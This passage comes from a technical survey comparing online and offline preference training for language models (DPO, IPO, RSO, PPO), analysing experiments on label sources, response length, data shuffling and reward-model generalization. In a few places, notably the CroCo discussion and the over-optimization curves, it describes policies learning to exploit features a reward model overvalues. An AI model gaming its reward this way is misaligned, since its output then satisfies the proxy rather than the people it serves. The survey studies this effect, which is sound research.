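The two RSO methods in the table use no new gold labels. Liu and colleagues introduced RSO, or rejection sampling optimization, in 2023. It fits a proxy reward model r̂ to the offline comparisons, draws several responses to each prompt, keeps a few of them, labels these with the proxy and runs DPO on the resulting pairs. It aims to train on responses distributed like those of π₀ · exp(r̂/β)/Z, the best policy for the proxy reward.

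Rejection sampling reaches that distribution by accepting each response with probability exp((r̂(x, y) − R(x))/β), where R(x) is the highest reward possible for the prompt. At β = 0.1, a response whose reward is 1 below the maximum is accepted about once in 22,000 tries. This experiment used 8 or 24 candidates per prompt, so the accepted responses can approximate the target poorly.

Xiong and colleagues designed multi-step RSO to avoid this problem. It lowers β from 0.5 to 0.3 and then to 0.1, uses 25,000 prompts at each step, and samples from the policy trained in the previous step. The rejection rule uses a much larger coefficient of 3, so a response with a reward 1 below the maximum has a 72% chance of being accepted. Because this filter is mild, most of the improvement probably comes from sampling from successively better policies.

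Multi-step RSO gains 0.44 over offline DPO, compared with 0.52 for the hybrid method. On UltraFeedback, the gains are 0.70 and 0.75. These gains are hard to explain with the covariance argument, because multi-step RSO uses the same 77,000 gold comparisons as offline DPO and so has the same uncertainty about the gold reward. The offline labels evidently contained enough information to train a policy with a reward of 2.59, but offline DPO failed to extract it.

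The hybrid method should then be compared with the best offline method, multi-step RSO, which it beats by 0.08. We can't conclude that new labels add only 0.08, because the two methods differ in other ways. The hybrid method has no separate reward model, and multi-step RSO draws about 600,000 candidate responses, roughly six times as many as the hybrid. A method that collected new gold labels and also refitted a reward model to them might do better than either, but Xiong and colleagues did not include one.

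The table also reports one trained policy for each method. With 5,000 test prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 0.7 percentage points, so the difference between 63% and 67% is unlikely to be due to the choice of prompts. But that standard error doesn't include the variation between training runs. If changing the random seed typically changed the gold reward by 0.1, the hybrid would still lead DPO but might fall behind multi-step RSO. A difference of 0.8 nats in KL divergence would also cancel its 0.08 lead over multi-step RSO.

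Xiong and colleagues evaluated the policies at several sampling temperatures and found that the hybrid's advantage over multi-step RSO was larger at lower temperatures, which is one reason to think the small lead is real.

### Length and the GPT-4 check

Response length is a possible confound because UltraRM-13B tends to give longer responses higher scores. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, measured an average correlation of 0.19 between UltraRM-13B's scores and response length, compared with 0.06 for a reward model of their own. The hybrid policy's mean response length rose from 161 in the first round to 243 in the second and 263 in the third.

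Length can't explain multi-step RSO's gain, because its responses average 240 and offline DPO's average 241. Length might explain part of the hybrid's remaining lead. The increase in length from 161 to 243 doesn't look specific to online labels, since offline DPO reaches almost the same length with 77,000 offline pairs.

Xiong and colleagues checked the gold model by having GPT-4 compare each method with offline DPO on 100 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the hybrid method scored 0.65 on HH-RLHF and multi-step RSO scored 0.57. With so few prompts, each score has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04, so the GPT-4 comparison can't establish which of the two methods is better.

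The paper gives two scores for the hybrid method on UltraFeedback. The summary table lists 0.59, but the detailed counts of 25 wins, 21 losses and 54 ties give 0.52. The row for RSO has the same three counts, so someone probably copied them into the hybrid's row by mistake. A score of 0.59 would also fit better with the hybrid's 66% win rate under the gold model on those prompts. If 0.52 is right, the hybrid had almost no advantage over offline DPO outside the training distribution when GPT-4 was the judge. Both scores are below the 0.60 for multi-step RSO, which uses no new labels.

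### Why a proxy trained on the same labels might help

A proxy reward model adds no information to the comparisons it was trained on, but it may make better use of them than DPO does. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a reward model generalizes better from the same number of comparisons because rewards are simpler than policies.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) tested this idea with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. A gold reward model based on Mistral-7B relabelled the HH-RLHF data. Offline DPO trained directly on those labels, while iterative DPO used them to fit a separate preference model. That model then labelled new responses for three rounds. The preference model and both policies started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, and all runs used the same optimizer, learning rate and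 batch size.

Iterative DPO performed better at both sizes without any new gold labels. The separate preference model matched the gold probabilities more closely than the preferences implied by the DPO policy did, and was more accurate on newly generated responses. Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on the original offline pairs, using the separate model's probabilities in addition to the hard labels. They report that this performs about as well as iterative DPO and cuts training time by about 42%.

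If that result is general, much of the "online" advantage requires neither new labels nor new responses. The 3B experiment suggests a smaller role for the separate model, because ordinary RSO also has one and gains only 0.10 over DPO. Multi-step RSO, which samples from improved policies, gains another 0.34. But the two RSO methods also used different rejection settings, so this comparison is only a rough indication.

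### Labels from a stronger language model

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, collected new labels at every training step. Their policy is PaLM 2-XS, the smallest Google PaLM 2 model they used. At each step it generates two responses to each of 128 prompts, and the much larger PaLM 2-L picks the better one in each pair. The offline methods train on existing human preferences for the same tasks, which are summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and being a helpful or harmless assistant. DPO uses β = 0.1 both online and offline.

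Human raters then compared the final policies:

| Task and loss | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins | Online quality (1–5) | Offline quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| TL;DR, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| TL;DR, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

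(SLiC is a further loss for preference pairs, which stops pushing once the preferred response leads by a set margin.)

These differences are large and come from human judgments, but the two arms had different numbers of labels. On TL;DR, online DPO overtook offline DPO after about 4,000 steps, when it had used 512,000 labels, about three times as many as Anthropic's dialogue data contain. Offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply around step 3,500, a sign of overfitting to a fixed dataset. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of an unlimited supply of labels more than the benefit of each label.

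The source of the labels matters at least as much. Guo and colleagues repeated the TL;DR experiment with smaller models as annotators and left the rest of the online method unchanged. With Gemini Pro as the judge, online DPO beat offline DPO 82.1% of the time when PaLM 2-L provided the labels, 46.7% with PaLM 2-S and 35.8% with PaLM 2-XS. Human raters gave the policy trained with the XS annotator a quality score of 3.41, about the same as the 3.46 for offline DPO. On this task, training with new labels on the policy's own responses beat training with old human labels only when the new labels came from the largest of the three annotators.

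A weak annotator did better in another test, which used PaLM 2-S as the policy and helpfulness as the task. Online DPO beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time with PaLM 2-XS as the annotator and 89.3% of the time with PaLM 2-L. Both the task and the policy differed from the earlier test, so it isn't clear which made the weak labels more useful.

Another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of new labels. Guo and colleagues trained two versions of online DPO, both of which sampled from the current policy. One version got its labels directly from PaLM 2-L. The other got them from a fixed reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's feedback, the same model they used for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The version with the fixed reward model won less than 30% of the time against the version with direct labels, as judged by Gemini Pro.

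This is evidence for collecting new labels, and it conflicts with the strong results of multi-step RSO. Guo and colleagues favour the explanation that the fixed model became unreliable as the policy moved away from the model's training data. The model may also have imitated PaLM 2-L poorly from the start, even on familiar responses. Checking its accuracy on responses from the reference policy and from the final policy would help distinguish these explanations.

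Classical RLHF, which samples on-policy but uses a fixed reward model fitted to the offline human labels, also did no better than offline DPO on TL;DR. When raters chose the best of four summaries, they picked online DPO's 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7% and RLHF's 6%.

Online DPO's responses were longer than the others. To control for this, Guo and colleagues grouped the TL;DR summaries by length and found higher quality scores for online DPO at each length. On the helpfulness task, they also tested two instructions telling the annotator to prefer shorter responses. One reduced mean length from about 120 tokens to 90 and the quality score from 4.08 to 3.72. The other reduced them to 40 tokens and 3.26, which is below offline DPO's 3.44, even though the labels were still collected during training. Changing the annotator's instructions can therefore affect quality scores more than switching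 from offline to online training.

The form of the label also matters. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, asked the AI annotator to give each response a numerical score instead of choosing between two responses, and found that the scores agreed better with human judgement. Their method, which trains on these scores, outperformed online DPO with AI preferences when GPT-4-Turbo judged the results. A theorem stated in terms of the number of binary labels does not distinguish between these kinds of feedback.

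### Reward models in place of human labellers

Asking a large language model about every pair is expensive, so other experiments use a ready-made reward model as the labeller. Xiong and colleagues did this in a second experiment, using the Zephyr project's fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. In each of three rounds, the policy generated eight responses per prompt, UltraRM-13B ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the pairs from all rounds so far.

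The final policy won 30.49% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, or 24.17% after correcting for length. The offline baseline is Zephyr's own DPO model, which Dong and colleagues list at 13.1% after the same correction. The iterative policy passed that baseline in the second round.

That baseline trained on UltraFeedback's existing comparisons, whose responses came from ChatGPT and several open models. The iterative policy trained on its own responses, ranked by UltraRM-13B, so the two policies differed in the source of both their responses and their labels. A later version with a stronger reward model and better prompts reached 34.79%, a gain of 10.6 points that did not come from moving from offline to online training.

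Dong and colleagues turned this procedure into a public recipe for LLaMA-3-8B, a 2024 model. They trained a reward model on a broad collection of open preference datasets and kept it fixed. They then trained the policy in three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, with 16 responses per prompt. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses and trained on the pairs using DPO, with β = 0.1 and the original fine-tuned model as the reference.

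| Policy (LLaMA-3-8B) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | Mean length on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 | – |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 | – |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 | 656 |
| Iterative DPO, length penalty | 38.1 | – | 22.1 | 382 |
| Iterative DPO, UltraRM-13B as labeller | 20.7 | – | 24.3 | 745 |

(MT-Bench and Arena-Hard are two more chat benchmarks with a language model as judge.)

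Iterative DPO beats offline DPO by 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2. Replacing the reward model with UltraRM-13B lowers iterative DPO's score by 10.6 points, which puts it below offline DPO. As in the PaLM 2 experiment, the online method loses its advantage when the labels get worse.

Length also affects the ranking. The policy trained with a length penalty gains 6.8 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 but loses 7 points on Arena-Hard, which had no length correction in this comparison. Its Arena-Hard score of 22.1 is slightly below that of offline DPO. Changing the judge's configuration on AlpacaEval also raised the main iterative policy's score from 31.3% to 37.2%.

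The improvement also appears only in conversation. On six academic benchmarks, including coding and grade-school mathematics, iterative and offline DPO differ by at most 1.4 points, and neither consistently scores higher.

Dong and colleagues compared complete training recipes, so the 8.8-point advantage does not measure the benefit of online labels at a fixed budget. Their reward model also adds information from its own training datasets. An offline method could get some of that information by training on the same datasets or using the reward model to relabel its existing pairs.

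The four experiments differ in which conditions they hold equal:

| Experiment | Equal label count and source | Equal computation | Labeller of new responses | Final judge | Control for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, 3B | yes | no | gold reward model | the same gold model; GPT-4 | lengths reported |
| Xiong and colleagues, 7B | no | no | UltraRM-13B | GPT-4 | regression |
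| Guo and colleagues | no | no | PaLM 2-L | people; Gemini Pro | comparison within length groups |
| Dong and colleagues | not held equal | not held equal | fixed reward model | language-model judges | regression on AlpacaEval 2 only |

Only the 3B experiment uses online labelling as the theorems define it. In the other three, the new labels come from an outside judge or reward model rather than directly from the source of the preferences used in the final evaluation.

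### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments suggest that online training does not always outperform offline training. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference training across languages, directly compares online and offline DPO, using the same external reward model to label the data for both. Offline DPO rose to about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there. Online DPO remained within 0.2 of the baseline throughout training and varied more.

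According to *CroCo*, online training creates a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit features that the reward model overvalues. Offline DPO uses the same reward model only once, before training, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit its errors. The comparison doesn't test this explanation separately, but the result is compatible with the theory, which guarantees a benefit only when the new labels reflect the true reward.

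*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about weak labellers. It trains a Qwen2.5-3B policy on labels from a fine-tuned model with 0.5 billion parameters. The method works well offline, but the paper warns that it may give worse results online unless developers keep updating the labeller as the policy changes. Those updates need new labels from a better source, and the weak labeller was meant to avoid that expense.

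Cost has also led developers to compromise between online and offline training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that fully online methods need a person or reward model available throughout training. It instead generates a batch of responses from the policy before training starts and mixes these with existing data. The policy then learns from some of its own responses, but gets no feedback on how its responses change during training.

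*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) treats expert feedback as the scarce resource. In one setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for alignment research experiments, with the larger Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Haiku also acts as the proxy reward model and receives both scores and written feedback from Opus. For each method, the paper measures how many expert samples it uses and how much it closes the gap between training on Haiku's own scores and training on Opus's scores. A test of the first prediction on a newer model would need these measurements, but it would also need an offline method that uses the same number of Opus samples.

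## Experiments that sample from the current model but add no new labels

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that labels from a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons add no information about people's preferences. The error bounds therefore give no obvious reason for an online run using these labels to beat an offline run on the original comparisons.

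Multi-step RSO had already beaten offline DPO under these conditions. In 2024, three groups compared online and offline training more directly, and two 2025 papers tried to explain why online training usually performed better.

### Online and offline training at equal KL divergence

In May 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most tightly controlled comparison. They used four datasets: OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. They relabelled all four with an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model.

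The offline arm trained a T5 policy with 770 million parameters directly on the gold labels. The online arm used the same labels to fit a proxy preference model of the same size. At each step, the current policy generated pairs of responses, and the proxy selected the better one in each pair. Both arms used the IPO loss and started from the same reference policy, which Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned on both preferred and rejected responses.

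The online run took 4,000 gradient steps of 32 pairs each, or 128,000 pairs in total, at β = 0.1. Tang and colleagues used one online configuration throughout, which earlier work had tuned on the summarization task. For offline training, they tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, up to 20,000 steps, and pooled the results. This gave offline training more chances to produce a good policy.

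They measured each checkpoint's win rate against a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts, with the gold model as judge, and plotted it against KL divergence from the reference. As KL divergence grows, the win rate in both arms rises and then falls, which is the usual pattern of over-optimization. The offline arm has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still overfit a finite set of labels.

Online training reached a higher peak on all four tasks and generally did better at equal KL divergence. Its lead was large on summarization and helpfulness and smaller on the other two tasks. The paper plots these results but gives no table of win rates, so the gaps are hard to state precisely. The prompts also came from the training data, so the experiment doesn't measure how well either policy handles new prompts.

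### Training on shuffled online data

The online policy might do better simply because it trains on a more useful set of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run, along with the proxy's label, and trained new policies on them offline.

If the pairs arrive in their original order, the offline run should reproduce the online run, because it starts from the same policy and makes the same updates. Tang and colleagues found that it nearly did, with the two runs' training statistics agreeing to about 0.1% for much of the run. They then shuffled the pairs and trained policies with several learning rates and values of β.

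This is a sharp test because shuffling changes only the order of the comparisons and keeps the same coverage, labels and number of pairs. The IPO loss, like the log-likelihood, is a sum over comparisons, so the sixth prediction, that order does not matter, also applies to it. If the online advantage came from which comparisons the run collected, a learner that fits its data exactly would keep the full advantage when trained on the shuffled dataset.

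Tang and colleagues found that, overall, training on the shuffled data was little better than training on the original offline dataset, which contradicts the sixth prediction. A little shuffling did no harm, but enough of it lowered performance.

Offline training on shuffled data came much closer to the online result on Chatbot Arena than on the other tasks, so coverage may explain most of the difference there. The results also changed with larger policies and with a different loss, which helps in working out why order mattered elsewhere.

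### Which assumption fails?

The argument that order doesn't matter assumes that training finds the exact minimizer of the loss. A real training run takes a few thousand steps, each on a small batch, and its final policy depends on the order of its updates. In a shuffled run, the first batches already include pairs from the end of the online run, which contain responses the untrained policy would almost never generate. Training can reduce the loss on such a pair by making the rejected response even less likely, with little effect on the responses the policy actually generates. In an online run, every update uses responses that the current policy generates.

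Another dataset from Tang and colleagues supports this explanation. They generated both responses in each pair with the final online policy and labelled the pairs with the gold model. Offline training on these pairs for 20,000 steps barely improved on the reference policy. The responses were good, and their gold labels contained information that the online run had never received, but the responses were far from the offline policy's starting distribution.

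They also tried two datasets with a larger contrast between the responses in each pair. One paired responses from the reference policy with responses from the online policy at step 800, and the other paired responses from steps 800 and 4,000. The dataset with reference responses gave better results, so closeness to the starting policy mattered more than contrast. But that dataset was not consistently better than the original one, whose responses were already close to the reference policy's.

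The preferred responses in the original dataset became less likely during every kind of run, and the decline was largest in offline training. Offline policies often learned to rank a pair by lowering the probability of both responses, with a larger drop for the rejected one. This reduces the loss but doesn't directly teach the policy to give better answers.

The argument about order also depends on realizability, the assumption that the policy network can represent the best policy. If it can't, the best approximation depends on which responses the loss weights most heavily. An online run keeps shifting that weight to the current policy's responses, while a shuffled run spreads it over responses from the whole history.

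Larger policies should come closer to realizability. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters and the same proxy model. On two of three tasks, the gap between online training and training on shuffled data shrank considerably as the policies grew. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank more slowly. This fits the explanation, but the larger policies also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, so the optimization changed along with the size.

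### The loss changes with the data source

Online and offline IPO can have different solutions even with exact optimization and a policy that can represent anything, because the online loss changes whenever the policy that supplies the responses changes.

For DPO with Bradley–Terry labels, this doesn't matter if data are unlimited and cover every response, because π⋆ minimizes all of these losses. For IPO it does matter. When both responses in each pair come from a policy μ, the minimizer is

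π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(p(y beats μ)/β) / Z(x),

where p(y beats μ) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from μ. Changing μ therefore changes the policy that training aims for.

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and C is best. Suppose the judge always prefers the better response, as in Tang and colleagues' experiment, where the sign of the preference model's output determines each label. At β = 0.1, training on unlimited pairs from the reference policy produces a policy that gives C 71% of the time. If the pairs always come from the current policy, the final policy gives C 94% of the time. Training on a shuffled dataset, with half its pairs from the reference policy and half from that final online policy, leads to 76%, so the order of the data matters even when the optimization works correctly.

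Comparing policies at equal KL divergence does not remove the difference. Raising β to about 0.145 in the online case gives both policies a KL divergence of 1.34 nats:

| Source of IPO's training pairs | A | B | C | Win rate against the reference | Win rate against a policy that always gives C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, β = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 89% | 35% |
| Current policy, β ≈ 0.145 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 86% | 40% |

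(Ties count as half a win.)

Which policy looks better depends on the opponent. Offline IPO maximizes its win rate against the policy that produced the dataset, minus the KL penalty, so it does well against the reference. The online version does better against a strong opponent. Tang and colleagues used a fixed opponent that they had trained online with the gold model. Some of the online advantage in their plots may therefore reflect the choice of opponent, although a three-response example isn't enough to estimate how much.

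The same formula helps explain the poor results with data from the final online policy. Tang and colleagues think theory predicts an improvement on the policy that produced the data, so they consider these results a failure of theory. They suggest that the prediction fails because a real policy covers only a small part of the space of responses.

Yet the formula doesn't guarantee such an improvement at a fixed β, even with full coverage. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses is as good as the final policy's, and the rest always lose to the final policy's. The good responses beat the final policy's half the time, so at β = 0.1 their weight relative to the rest rises by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The optimal policy then gives a good response only 13% of the time.

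Tang and colleagues also tested a loss that trains only on the preferred response in each pair and ignores the rejected one. Online training still did better, except on Chatbot Arena, where offline training did about as well. This time, training on the shuffled data gave results close to those of online training.

That fits the argument about changing losses. With this new loss, the policy that best fits the shuffled data is the average of the distributions of preferred responses from all stages of the run. A mixture's win rate is the average of its component policies' win rates, and its KL divergence is at most the average of theirs. The best-fitting policy should therefore be close to the online curve, at an intermediate KL divergence.

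The shuffling result is therefore strong evidence that coverage alone doesn't explain the online advantage for IPO. It is weaker evidence against the bounds, because they apply to exact maximum-likelihood learners with linear rewards. Repeating the experiment with DPO, labels sampled from a Bradley–Terry model and a weaker opponent would separate the effect of optimization from the effect of IPO's changing target.

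### PPO and DPO on the same labels

Comparisons of PPO with offline DPO are easier to find than tests of online IPO, but they are less controlled because PPO and DPO differ in much more than the source of their responses.

In April 2024, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared PPO, offline DPO and iterative DPO. Their dialogue experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and human labels from HH-RLHF. Iterative DPO trained on the model's own responses, labelled by a learned reward model, so neither it nor PPO required new human labels. A separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the results:

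| Method | OpenAssistant reward | Wins against the fine-tuned model | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.532 | – | – |
| Offline DPO | 0.611 | 53% | 16% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54% | 13% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58% | 13% |

Iterative DPO closes about 63% of the gap in reward between offline DPO and PPO. Sampling from the current model and labelling the samples with a reward model therefore seems to explain much of PPO's lead. The rest may come from the reinforcement-learning algorithm or its tuning. The differences are smaller in win rates judged by GPT-4. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred PPO to offline DPO 42% of the time and offline DPO 30% of the time, and the rest were ties.

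The differences were larger on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. With Llama 2 7B, offline DPO gave safe responses 95.8% of the time, iterative DPO 99.9% and PPO 99.5%. The new responses used in iterative DPO made the model safer but not more helpful. Its helpfulness score was 2.96 below that of the dataset's official model, compared with 2.86 below for offline DPO and 1.69 above for PPO.

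The offline result on SafeRLHF also depended heavily on the starting model and the preference data. DPO's safety rate was only 55.4% when training started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions. Further fine-tuning on safe responses from the preference dataset raised the rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. PPO reached 99.5% from the original model. An experimenter who tested DPO only from that model would have greatly overestimated the benefit of online training for safety.

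PPO's results also depend on how it is implemented. In a programming test with CodeLlama-34B, baseline PPO solved 18.0% of introductory problems, while the fine-tuned model solved 38.6%. Normalizing the advantages, which measure how much better a response scores than expected, raised PPO's figure to 38.1%. A larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference policy to 44.4%.

That last change lets the model move further from the original policy, as resetting the reference between rounds does. On HH-RLHF, the change raised the reward only slightly, from 0.716 to 0.718.

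In these programming experiments, test cases checked each new program and supplied the true reward. PPO therefore received new information throughout training, so the results do not belong with the tests of equal label information. They still show how badly DPO can do with accurate feedback. PPO solved 22.4% of competition problems from CodeContests, iterative DPO solved 3.2% and offline DPO solved none, compared with 15.2% for the fine-tuned model.

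Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a broader comparison in June 2024. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, on five preference datasets. For each dataset, DPO and PPO's reward model used exactly the same labelled pairs, up to 60,908 of them. The scores are averages over factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following:

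| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

The fine-tuned model scored 56.8 before preference training. PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, and Ivison and colleagues found the difference statistically significant. The choice of dataset mattered far more, since DPO's scores on the best and worst datasets differed by 6.3 points.

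PPO's lead over DPO also varied widely by skill and dataset. On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 1.3 higher in reasoning and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Nearly all of the safety gain came from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On Nectar, PPO scored 8 points lower than DPO in truthfulness but 6.6 higher in coding.

The advantage persisted with Llama 3 8B, a newer model at the time. DPO scored 64.1 on average, compared with 64.9 for PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. (A sentence in the paper's text has DPO ahead, but its table shows the opposite.)

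On-policy training with a reward model can also use prompts without labelled responses. Ivison and colleagues trained the 13B policy on questions from the training set of GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, and used a 70B reward model to score its answers. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 46% to 62%, compared with 58% when they used the same reward model with UltraFeedback prompts. The bounds assume that training and test prompts come from the same distribution, so they don't account for the gain from switching to GSM8K prompts. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mixture didn't raise the overall average.

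### Are rewards easier to learn than policies?

Xiong and colleagues suggested that a reward model generalizes better than a policy trained on the same comparisons, and Tang and colleagues found some evidence for this. Their proxy preference models classified about 70% to 90% of training pairs correctly, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. The proxy models were also more accurate than the policies on responses generated during the online run, but their accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original data.

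A policy's accuracy as a classifier poorly predicted the quality of its responses. Among offline policies, Tang and colleagues found little correlation between accuracy on the preference dataset and win rate. The online policies won more often but classified the dataset's pairs slightly worse than chance. Online training depends on the accuracy of the proxy that labels the responses, not on the policy's own accuracy.

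The comparison between proxy and policy was not quite fair, because the proxy was given both responses together and a policy has to score each one separately. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, March 2025) removed this difference. It first proved that, under idealized assumptions, going through a reward model has no benefit.

The core of the proof is short. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly those rewards that have the form β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) for some policy π that the network can represent. Maximum likelihood then selects the reward of some policy π̂. The best policy for that reward is

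π₀ · exp(log(π̂/π₀)) = π̂,

which is the policy that DPO would have found directly. The result holds for any number of labels and any coverage, as long as both methods optimize exactly. An advantage for online training must therefore come from a failure of these assumptions.

Swamy and colleagues then tested the equivalence on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models of several sizes, including one with 1.4 billion parameters. The policies and reward models started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same human preferences. Both arms used DPO with the same hyperparameters. In the online arm, the policy generated 25 responses to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst.

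Online DPO won more often than offline DPO with GPT-4o as the judge, even with the same number of gradient steps. Running online DPO after offline DPO improved the policy further without additional human labels. Each condition had three random seeds, so the results are less likely to depend on a lucky run than those of experiments that report one policy per method.

The comparison is inexact for two reasons. First, the online pairs contrast the best and worst of 25 responses, while the offline pairs are ordinary comparisons. Second, the new dataset turns the reward model's ranking into hard labels. If the reward model's scores for two responses differ by 0.2, the Bradley–Terry model gives the higher-scoring one a 55% chance of being preferred, but the dataset records it as the winner. DPO then trains the model to widen the difference far beyond the reward model's estimate, which has an effect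 similar to lowering β.

Online DPO after offline DPO also used the offline policy as its new reference, so the policy was less tightly constrained to stay close to the original model. Swamy and colleagues partly addressed this concern by measuring a combination of data likelihood and KL divergence from the reference, which the online step improved too.

They also tested whether online data merely makes optimization easier. If so, more of it should help, but nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the win rate. In another experiment, they replaced the human comparisons with GPT-4o's comparisons of responses from the fine-tuned policy. Online DPO starting from the fine-tuned policy then did only about as well as offline DPO, because the offline pairs already came from that policy. A further round of online DPO starting from the offline DPO policy still helped.

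This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that data close to the starting policy are useful. It also shows that the size of the online advantage depends on the source of the responses in the offline dataset, even if the online run adds no information.

Swamy and colleagues favour a different explanation, which they call the generation–verification gap. Recognizing a good summary may be easier than writing one. In that case, a simple reward function fits the preferences, while the best policy is complicated. Training a reward model before the policy limits the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas offline DPO has to search among all policies.

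One experiment tested whether rewards were easier to learn by comparing a standard reward model with two ways of using a policy as a reward model. Standard reward models predicted held-out human preferences best. Models that had to express the reward as a sum over tokens did worse, and models that also used DPO's reference policy did worst. The ranking was the same when the models were used to select the best of many responses, so the standard reward model also gave the most useful signal on new responses.

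Reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as ones of the same size, and larger ones brought no clear gain. Swamy and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward for summarization is simple. Ivison and colleagues' results suggest that the finding may not extend to other tasks. When they used a reward model to choose among 16 responses from the 13B policy, a 13B reward model improved the average score by 5.8 points and a 70B one by 10.3. Yet using the 70B model in PPO raised the average across all benchmarks only from 62.2 to 62.8, so a reward model that is better at choosing responses doesn't necessarily produce a much better policy.

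### Mismatched reward and policy models

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, ask what happens when one of the two models is too weak to represent the truth. Their paper first appeared in May 2025 and was published at the ICML conference in 2026. With unlimited data and exact optimization, they prove the following:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
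|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent π⋆** | RLHF and DPO both reach π⋆ | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot represent π⋆** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

If the policy is too weak, classical two-stage RLHF still learns the right reward and finds the best policy that the network can represent. DPO fits the policy directly to preferences, and the policy that fits them best may not have the highest value of the regularized objective. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO can't reach the best representable policy, even with true preference labels and a sampling scheme designed to match the RLHF objective.

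In the most realistic case, neither model is expressive enough. If both can represent the same set of rewards, RLHF and offline DPO give equally good policies, in agreement with Swamy and colleagues' theorem. Online DPO can then beat both, because its data show which errors matter for the current policy's responses. But in this part of the theory, online DPO uses true preferences for the new responses, so the result explains a benefit of new labels better than it explains Tang and colleagues' results with a fixed proxy.

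Shi and colleagues tested these cases on GPT-2-large, an old model with 774 million parameters, using safety prompts and another GPT-2 model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when the reward model was perfect and the policy was weak, but lost when the reward model was weak, whether the policy was weak or fully trainable. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss when both were weak to an especially poor reward model.

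Both methods sampled from the current policy, so these experiments separate the effect of a reward model from that of on-policy sampling. But the methods had different label information, because RLHF with a weak reward model had to rely on that model, including its errors, while online DPO, as the paper defines it, learns from the true preferences.

A second part of the theory, on limited data, comes closer to Swamy and colleagues' explanation. Shi and colleagues point out that rewards and policies are equally hard to learn in the simplest linear setting, where one set of weights scores the whole response. Xiong and colleagues' theorems assume such a setting, so their bounds can't reflect the advantage of a reward model that is easier to learn than a policy.

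The difference appears when the policy generates one token at a time. A reward model only has to score the finished response, but to choose the first token, the policy also has to account for how the reference policy would probably continue after each option. These expected continuations can depend on many features even if the true reward depends on only a few.

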